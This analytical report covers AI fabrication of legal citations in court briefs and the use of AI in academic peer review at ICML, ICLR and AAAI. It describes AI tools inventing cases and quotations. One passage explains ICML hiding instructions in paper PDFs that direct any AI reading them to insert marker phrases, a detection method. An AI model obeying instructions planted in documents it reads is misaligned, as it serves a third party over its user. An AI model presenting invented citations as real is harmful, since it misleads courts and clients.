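An AI system can write a brief with dozens of citations in minutes, but the other side needs hours to check them. Feldman's brief cited about 60 cases. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes one minute to confirm that a case exists and ten to confirm that it supports the point. Confirming that all 60 exist would take an hour, and confirming that they support the brief's points would take another ten. The client of the lawyer who does the checking usually pays for that time.

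Courts have started to shift some of this cost. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered an appellant's lawyers to pay just over $8,000 to opponents who had identified the errors and filed a detailed bill, according to Barago. A federal court in California let a party withdraw a faulty motion and refile it without the fake citations, but didn't let it replace them with new authorities. But in another New York case, a judge refused fees to a defendant whose reply papers hadn't mentioned the fake cases.

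In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to pay their opponents' fees because of fabricated citations, and left the trial court to set the amount (California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026)). Leaving the amount to the trial court in *Noland* would have removed one of Yadegari's two obstacles.

These awards can compensate a lawyer who finds a fabricated citation, but they don't cover the hours spent checking briefs that have none. Those hours would make up most of the cost if every lawyer checked everything. As fabrications become rarer, checking also becomes less worthwhile unless it gets cheaper.

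### From invented cases to false quotations

Software now makes the crudest errors easy to find. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains which errors this catches and which need a person to catch them. The court cases include examples of some of these errors.

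| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Twigg* | Looking up the citation |
| Invented quotation from a real case | *Schimmel*, in *Noland* | Searching the text of the decision |
| Real case cited for something it doesn't support | *Peake v. Underwood*, in *Noland* | Reading the decision |
| Real case that a court has since overturned | Found in tests of AI-written briefs | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings |
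| A needless concession to the other side | Found in the same tests | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The tests in the last two rows came from the legal AI company Harvey. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Barago likewise finds that invented quotations are often attributed to real sources. Such errors could plausibly make up a growing share of what reaches the courts, because lookup tools remove invented cases first. But most of the errors in *Noland* were already false quotations from real cases in 2025, and none of these sources measures the mix of errors over time.

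Whether AI can check citations depends on what it checks them against. Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that decided *Noland*, concludes that AI cannot verify AI. That is a fair criticism of Mostafavi's method of asking one chatbot after another. Models trained on similar text may fail to flag the same invented quotation, so the second and third chatbots could miss many of the same errors as the first. A tool that looks for the citation in a database of real decisions doesn't have this problem, and several AI assistants can now connect to Free Law Project's records.

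Tools with access to real sources still make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research products of this kind gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those products are now old. In the later randomised trial, law students produced about as much invented material with the AI product that looked up sources as they did without AI.

The judges in *Dec* reminded lawyers that they can check citations by submitting entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial research services. Court staff could do the same with every brief, which would catch most invented cases even when the opponent was too busy to look. The Minnesota court in *Nuvola* objected to being the last safeguard, but for this narrow task, one automatic check by the court may be more reliable than depending on every opponent. Law firms could also require this check before filing. Sanders's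 firm already required its lawyers to review AI research personally, but he admitted breaking that policy.

### What the Charlotin database counts

The main source for the scale of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations and doesn't try to cover every fake citation.

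The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, roughly a third of the total. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These total 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. But the database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Two weeks of new decisions could hardly account for the other 254, so Charlotin probably added many older cases later. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow too, so some of the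 decline may disappear.

Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He offers a reference checker with paid plans, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so he has little commercial reason to play the problem down. Better AI is a plausible explanation, but a court can only write about an error that someone has caught. If AI systems invent fewer cases and more quotations, the count could fall faster than the number of errors. The database therefore can't supply the detection rate in the volume model, because nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed.

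### Carelessness and expertise

These cases can be read as showing only that some AI users were careless, and nothing about their opponents' expertise. Mostafavi, Feldman and Sanders filed citations they hadn't verified. Their opponents didn't need AI or rare skill to catch them, only the time to look up the cases. When the courts imposed sanctions, they sanctioned the lawyers who filed the fake citations, or those lawyers' firms or clients, and not the opponents who missed them. The cases also don't show that lawyers who use AI are better at spotting an opponent's fabrications.

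But checks exist partly to catch carelessness. Knowing which authorities matter is part of a lawyer's expertise, and the lawyers in *Landberg* were using it when they concentrated on the issues that could decide the case. They could safely ignore the other authorities only if they could assume that whoever wrote a brief had at least found the cases it cited. AI has made that assumption less reliable for every lawyer, including those who have never used it.

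Fabricated citations seem to have done limited damage to the outcomes of cases so far. In *Noland*, *Landberg* and *Dec*, the side that cited fake cases lost anyway, and the main harm was other people's wasted time. The dispute over Kyra is more troubling because the side that cited fake cases won, and the order relied on those cases. The appeal judges noted, though, that the commissioner might have reached the same result using genuine law. A false quotation in a winning brief is probably the hardest to discover, because the losing lawyer, who had the most reason to check it, has already missed it.

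## ICML 2026: reviewers allowed to use AI and reviewers forbidden to

Courts have mostly made AI rules for the lawyers who file briefs, but in 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made them for reviewers. ICML publishes full papers, which computer scientists often value as highly as journal articles. Its 2026 edition received 24,661 submissions, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. Some reviewers could use AI and others could not, and the organisers decided part of the assignment at random.

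### Two policies for one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers surveyed past reviewers before replacing that rule. In one survey, 74 of the 500 people they asked replied. About 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed AI. Half said they would require a ban for reviews of their own papers. These figures are rough, but neither group looked small enough to ignore, so the organisers offered both policies.

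The conservative policy banned large language models (LLMs) throughout reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could upload the paper to an AI service that didn't train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask the AI to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. ICML suggested that they write their assessment outside the AI system and then use AI only to polish it. If reviewers did this, AI would affect their wording but would be less likely to make them all miss the same errors.

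Authors chose whether to require the AI ban for their paper's reviewers or allow either policy, and reviewers stated a preference. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, and those who did had to be willing to review under it themselves. Among the 16,824 reviewers whom the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the policy allowing AI and 49.9% accepted either. Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. Papers under the ban went only to reviewers under the ban, while other papers could have reviewers of both kinds. Only the reviewer knew which policy they were following, and even the area chairs, senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, couldn't see it.

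### Randomising papers and randomising reviewers

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) made two randomised comparisons in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. For the paper comparison, they randomly moved 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

The reviewer comparison included reviewers who accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed AI. Of these, 1,008 were randomly assigned to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The comparison covered the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so both groups were judging the same work.

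| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Reviewers on the same paper: permissive minus ban (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 (−0.067 to +0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 (−0.064 to +0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 (+44 to +354) |
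| Quality, as rated by area chairs | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to +0.097) |

The half-point difference in acceptance has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the permissive policy could have lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by up to 2.7 points or raised it by up to 1.7.

Reviews were longer under the permissive policy, by about 7% in the comparison of papers (250 characters, range 204 to 296) and about 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers. Kim and colleagues found a difference in quality only in the comparison of papers. Area chairs had rated each review from 0 to 6, and the researchers converted these ratings to standard deviations above or below each chair's average. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy scored 0.08 standard deviations higher (range 0.05 to 0.12), and adjusting for length removed half of this small difference. Length can mislead people who rate reviews.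 In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

The two results on quality don't conflict, because the range for the reviewer comparison includes 0.08. But randomising papers also changed who reviewed them. Reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy could review only papers that allowed AI, and they may write longer or better reviews anyway. Everyone in the reviewer comparison had agreed to work under either policy, so that comparison is the better guide to how a policy affects a reviewer's work, although it is less precise.

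### The effect of a policy and the effect of AI

In July 2026, after the reviewing had finished, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 participants, most of them reviewers. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used AI anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used it, and 36.5% had done something the policy explicitly forbade. They used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2%), to draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%), or to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known where the limit was.

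The trial therefore compared a group in which some people used AI with a group in which more people did. If a policy affects reviews only by changing how many reviewers use AI, then

effect of the policy = change in the share of reviewers using AI × average effect of AI on the reviewers who changed

The share differed by 69 percentage points according to the survey, but an AI-text detector suggests a much smaller gap. Kim and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group in the reviewer comparison. It classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of about 13 points.

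Neither figure is reliable. The survey covered a small, self-selected group, left out people the organisers had caught breaking the rules, and included many reviewers who had chosen their own policy, so it probably understates how many reviewers broke the ban. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Pangram on old reviews that people had certainly written without AI. Pangram flagged none of them, though it may have seen those reviews in training. If it is nearly as accurate on new reviews, about half of the reviews under the ban contained AI text.

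Pangram is worse at showing what reviewers used AI for. In the same tests, it labelled as "AI" 3.1% of human reviews that AI had only polished, when "mixed" would have been more accurate. It also can't detect a reviewer who asked AI to explain a paper and then wrote the review alone. The true gap in AI use is probably between 13 and 69 points.

In the reviewer comparison, the policies could have changed the average score by about 0.07 at most. If AI use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies, using AI would change a reviewer's score by no more than about 0.1. If it differed by only 13 percentage points, AI could change the score by more than half a point on a six-point scale without the trial detecting it. The results are therefore strong evidence that the choice of policy had little effect on average scores, but weaker evidence that AI use had little effect.

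In the survey, 76.2% of reviewers who used AI said it had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said it had saved them time. But the area chairs' ratings in the reviewer comparison show no improvement in quality. METR's programmers also thought AI had helped them more than it had. The ICML trial didn't measure time, though, and if reviewers can write equally good reviews faster, that would be valuable for a conference with so many submissions.

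### Whether reviewers found more errors

The trial did not measure whether reviewers found the errors in papers. Reviewers could have missed more or fewer errors with no change in average scores, confidence or acceptance. The area chairs' ratings wouldn't necessarily reflect a difference either. The chairs rated reviews on insight and helpfulness, and they would often have to know about an error to notice that a reviewer had missed it. The lowest grade was partly for reviews that seemed entirely AI-generated, so a chair who suspected AI might have marked down an accurate review.

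Human reviewers may miss most errors even without AI. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. If detection is usually that poor, AI could double the detection rate and the average score would barely change.

The permissive policy didn't mention using AI to check technical correctness, such as the mathematics or the experiments, though this is the use most likely to affect error detection. In the survey, 40.7% of reviewers under that policy said they had used AI this way. Nobody has reported how many real errors these checks found, or how often they wrongly reassured a reviewer.

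AI could also make reviewers of the same paper miss the same errors. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. If two reviewers chose tools independently in these proportions, they would choose the same brand more than a third of the time.

The trial shows no sign that reviewers' scores became more alike under the permissive policy. If they had, and each reviewer's scores varied as much as before, disagreements would have cancelled out less and papers' average scores would have varied more. The standard deviation of the averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy. But this is weak evidence about whether reviewers miss the same errors, because two reviewers can disagree about a paper's importance and still overlook the same mistake in a proof.

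### Hidden instructions in the papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers could catch some rule-breakers without relying on a detector. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI system that read it to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the paper normally wouldn't see the instruction. If a reviewer uploaded the paper and pasted in the AI's answer, the review would probably contain both phrases.

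The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person also checked every flagged review by hand.

The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers. All of them had asked for the ban or said they would accept either policy. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews.

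The organisers could also punish some reviewers through their own submissions, because every ICML paper must have a qualified author nominated as a reviewer. They rejected 497 papers for which 398 of the offenders were the nominated reviewers. The original announcement had linked these papers to all 506 offenders, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March. Any co-authors had their paper rejected too, whether or not they knew what the reviewer had done.

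This method mostly catches careless people. Agarwal and colleagues say it isn't hard to get around, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It caught about 5% of the reviewers under the ban. The 22.5% who admitted using AI in the survey were not among them, because the survey excluded those who had been caught.

The same test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action. The ban may have discouraged some copying, but most reviewers weren't randomised, and people who like using AI tended to choose the permissive policy. Deleting flagged reviews only under the ban may also have improved that group's average quality in the trial, but only slightly, because so few reviews were flagged.

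Some survey respondents argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Such rules also give reviewers a reason to hide their AI use, as employees in other fields often do. An ICML area chair couldn't have arranged for one reviewer with AI and one without, because the conference kept the policies secret and many reviewers didn't follow them.

### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

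ICML's policies covered the reviewers' use of AI, but authors use it too. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text AI had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. These were the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

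| | Unassisted review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers gave higher ratings to both AI-assisted papers and other papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for the AI-assisted ones. Adjusting for the papers' subject areas barely changed this gap. It looks like favouritism, which would be a serious problem for a conference that matched authors who use AI with reviewers who use AI.

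The gap shrank when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, and other papers 0.24 points higher. The remaining gap of 0.096 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They then set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, compared papers of similar quality, and found no significant favouritism at any quality level.

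Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient with weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers are weak. Suppose that AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to any other, and that 80% of AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 40% of the others. AI-assisted papers would then gain 0.4 points on average and the others 0.2. That gap of 0.2 would appear even if no reviewer cared whether AI had helped write the paper.

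Most of the original 0.38 seems to have come from differences between the papers, but some favouritism may remain. The quality groups contained between 29 and 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest effect, and an analysis that compared different papers of similar quality still found one among middling papers.

The leniency towards weak papers is a bigger concern for error detection, because a review is most useful as a check when the paper is bad. AI-assisted reviewers rated weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, while the two groups roughly agreed on good papers. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write entire reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, so people who use AI seem to correct much of its leniency.

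Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, had already found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores. When they compared matched pairs of similar papers, borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

Both studies are observational. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, and a reviewer who is short of time may turn to AI and also read less critically. The ICML trial avoided this problem by randomising, and found no difference in scores. Whether it contradicts the earlier results depends on how much the policies changed AI use. The 0.24 points that unassisted papers gained at ICLR would be about 0.14 on ICML's shorter scale. If AI use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies, the expected difference in scores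 is about 0.09, just outside the trial's range. If it differed by 13 percentage points, the expected difference is 0.02, which the trial could easily have missed. Reviewers under the permissive policy were also told not to ask AI for a judgement, which may have prevented some of the leniency.

Area chairs use AI as well. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in up to 49% of the summaries that area chairs wrote for ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 surveyed had used AI, often to combine the reviews. So a paper whose authors had insisted on the ban could still have had an area chair who relied on AI.

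### AI feedback after the review

ICLR tested a more limited role for AI in 2025. Reviewers wrote their reviews first, and about an hour later an AI system sent some of them private comments, which they could ignore. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and cost about 50 cents per review. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews didn't need any.

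Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Reviewers who revised their reviews added 80 words, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, and asked two AI researchers to compare the versions before and after revision without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This shows that good use of the feedback improved a review, but it is little evidence about the average reviewer, who changed nothing.

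Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, but the difference was not significant. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar say this fits the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion between authors and reviewers without arguing for or against the paper. Authors did write 6% longer replies.

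The AI at ICLR commented only after reviewers had formed an opinion, so it couldn't influence their first reading. The alerts in the German mammography study likewise appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement. But ICLR's designers told the AI not to suggest new ideas, so it wouldn't tell a reviewer about an error they had missed. It also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain and quote the paper as proof.

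NeurIPS's 2026 trial should separate the effect of AI from the effect of a policy more clearly. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, with an AI assistant and little guidance, or with the assistant and structured guidance. The conference supplies the assistant and logs every exchange, so researchers can see what reviewers asked it, though not whether they also used another tool. Reviewers and authors must both consent, which may attract people who already like AI. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. To also measure error detection, the organisers would need to include papers with known errors and count how many of those errors each group found.

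## AI reviews compared with expert human reviews of research papers

Both of ICML's policies required people to write their own reviews. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers compared reviews written entirely by AI with reviews by some of the best human referees. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that the AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers could construct. If they are right, editors may wonder whether a referee who works without AI is still a useful check on a paper.

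### 134 pairs of reviews

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose each referee. The service pays referees well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, ten of which had two reviews, for 134 reviews in total. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. AI reviews would presumably compare better against reviews by unpaid journal referees with less time.

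Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the paper and the human referees' instructions but had no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews, so that no model judged a review by a model from the same company. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

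GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned AI reviews in 132 of 134 pairs, and in the other two its preference changed with the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was AI-written, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. With so few judgments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, so the editors clearly preferred the AI reviews, though probably less consistently than GPT-5.5 did.

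To test whether AI judges simply prefer AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and they also compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. GPT-5.5 had made its overall rankings without seeing the papers. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the result held when GPT-5.5 had the papers, and that it then preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

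The researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. In the matched AI reviews, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) found a claim that the paper contradicted, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections to King and Worthington's study. King and Worthington say their sample ranged from statistical to purely qualitative studies, but critics found very little qualitative work in it. An AI model generated the criteria for comparing reviews. The editors who judged the reviews hadn't read the papers and may not have been specialists in their subjects, so they could judge how thorough a review seemed but often not whether it was right. The count of incorrect claims is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the editors or the criteria.

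### Wrong claims and missed errors

King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims measures something like false alarms, such as a referee wrongly saying that a paper lacks a control group. It is a poor measure of how many real errors each reviewer missed, because a referee can overlook a fatal flaw without making an incorrect claim. They also didn't measure whether the reviews led authors to improve their papers, or what would happen if everyone switched to AI reviewing.

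A human review that ranks below an AI review can still be useful. As in the pair model, a weaker second reader is valuable if they find what the first one misses, and ranking the two reviews doesn't show whether the human referee did this.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, measured missed errors more directly. He planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other journals. Four current models reviewed the altered articles. The best found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%.

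Human referees might do no better. In the machine learning experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one review in 79 identified the planted flaw. But the two experiments used different flaws in different fields, so a fair comparison would require human referees to review the same altered articles.

Hamroun's models also reviewed the original articles, and 75.6% of their reviews recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Some of this harshness may be justified, because a published article may still have needed more work. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for every article can't help an editor choose between them.

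### BMJ Open and a cardiology journal

Two other comparisons from 2026 used ordinary journal reviews and reached different conclusions. Human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini produced 41 reviews, and the journal already had 77 by human referees. Two investigators reformatted all the reviews to hide their origin, and two editors scored them. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. In the paper's table, the AI reviews scored significantly higher on six of seven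 criteria, but the researchers report five in their summary.

However, the AI's recommendations matched the journal's final decisions for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human referees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The humans had an advantage because the editors had presumably read their reviews before deciding. The decisions are also an imperfect standard, since all the rejected manuscripts were eventually published.

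Zancanaro and colleagues found that an AI review and a human review agreed on whether to reject a manuscript 87.2% of the time, while two human reviews agreed 80.0% of the time. They see this as a reduction in noise. It could also mean that the AI shares the human referees' mistakes. Counting a recommendation as wrong if it differed from the journal's decision,

both wrong = (AI wrong + human wrong − AI and human disagree) ÷ 2

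which gives (31.7% + 32.5% − 12.8%) ÷ 2, or about 26%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 10% of the time. When the AI was wrong, a human referee was therefore wrong too in roughly 80% of cases, compared with roughly 70% for two human referees. These are rough estimates from one small study, but they give no reason to assume that an AI reviewer brings a more independent opinion than another person would.

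### Newer models and different measures

Studies disagree partly because they tested different models. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes how an information scientist asked six OpenAI models to review the same 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them. The later o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two-thirds, although the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. The models had no target acceptance rate to indicate how selective to be. But they all had the same papers and instructions, so the differences in their acceptance rates must come from the models.

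Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, likewise found AI reviewers too generous and overconfident. They compared 11,000 reviews from five models with human reviews of 1,000 machine learning papers and found that the models often overlooked weaknesses that human referees had raised. However, three of the five were small models, and the most capable, GPT-5, dated from August 2025. GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics in 76% of its reviews, compared with 43% for human referees and 29% for DeepSeek-V3. Its ratings agreed with human ratings about as much as human ratings agreed with each other.

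Other differences come from the measure used, most clearly in the cardiology study, where the same AI reviews scored higher than the human ones for quality but matched the journal's decisions no more often. Żurawicki and colleagues used human comments as the standard, so an AI review gets no credit for a valid criticism that the humans missed.

| Study | AI | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Which review is better, judged by GPT-5.5 | AI won 132 of 134 pairs |
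| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Quality scores from two editors | AI 13.2, humans 11.4 |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | The same reviews | Agreement with the journal's decision | AI 67.5%, humans 71.9% |
| Hamroun | Four current models | Planted flaws found | 17.0% to 60.5% |

In the *CMU Paper Reviewer* project, expert scientists judged each comment in a review separately. By this measure, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human referee on 48.6% of papers. The project differed from King and Worthington's study in using another model, human judges, and the best human review of each paper for comparison, so it is impossible to say which of these explains the different results.

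Leniency seems to depend mainly on the model and prompt, and the current models in Hamroun's study were mostly too harsh. The missed flaws are harder to attribute to outdated models. The AI's advantage is largest when reviews are judged as writing, and smaller or unknown when they can be checked against something outside the review.

### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest test of AI reviewing used AI reviews alongside human ones. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. After removing papers that broke its rules, it gave each of the remaining 22,977 at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review.

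The system, built on GPT-5, produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. BestHub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26* puts the cost at under $1 a paper, so the AI reviews for the whole conference cost less than $23,000.

Verma reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement, but thought the reviews overemphasized minor issues. About half of the committee members and chairs who responded agreed that the AI had found problems human referees would have missed. Only about one in seven said an AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it hadn't.

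Perhaps most of the additional problems were too small to matter. The committee may also have discounted the AI's criticisms, as radiologists did at some consensus conferences. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it recorded opinions about errors, and no known errors had been planted in the papers. The human referees could also have been using AI, so the arrangement didn't necessarily combine AI-aided and unaided reading.

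### Journals without enough referees

Editors can't always choose between a human review and an AI review, because they may have trouble getting the human one. Himel Mondal, a journal editor, had to ask at least 30 people on average to find two referees, according to the peer review newsletter Scalene. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), the computational biologist Turner reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected his paper without review because submissions had risen faster than its reviewing capacity. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months.

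Since authors are producing more papers with AI, the delays can grow much faster than the number of submissions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* explains that a journal near its reviewing capacity has to accept longer delays or lower its standards. In the simplest textbook model of a queue,

average time to a decision = time needed to handle one paper ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

In the model, a journal using 80% of its capacity takes five times the handling time to reach a decision. At 95%, it takes 20 times the handling time, although submissions have risen by less than a fifth. Real journals can refuse papers or recruit more referees, but the model shows why a modest rise in submissions can overwhelm a journal that was coping.

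Referees under this pressure may use AI themselves. Scalene reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science* now contain some AI-generated text. An editor who wants a review done without AI can't assume they'll get one by sending an ordinary invitation.

### Sending simpler studies to AI

Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, public health researchers at Texas A&M University, propose that journals use AI to review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews (structured summaries of existing research). Journals would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. Human referees would review experiments, qualitative research, studies that follow people over time and other complex work (Texas A&M University, *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review*, 2026).

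Authors would have to consent to AI review, and the journal would run a closed system that doesn't keep manuscripts or train on them. Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would carry less prestige and regards this as part of the design, because it would reward researchers for doing more demanding studies.

The plan would save referees' time for the papers that most need it. Its weak point is the assumption that simple studies take less judgement to review. Doctors often rely on systematic reviews to choose treatments, and omitting one important trial can change a review's conclusion even if the review is otherwise well organised.

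Maddock and Patterson would therefore have people recheck a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers and use any discrepancies to recalibrate the system. How well this works depends on the size of the sample and the skill of the referees. Suppose the AI misses the same kind of flaw in 20 of 1,000 papers, and people recheck 50 of the 1,000. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20 flawed papers. If a referee notices the flaw only 40% of the time, the chance of catching it falls to about a third.

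Unaided referees could remain valuable for rechecking samples of papers even if AI writes better reviews than they do, because someone who used the same AI system would probably miss the same flaws. But a journal that wants good unaided referees has to keep them in practice, and they would see fewer of the simpler studies under this plan.

### The same mistake in every journal

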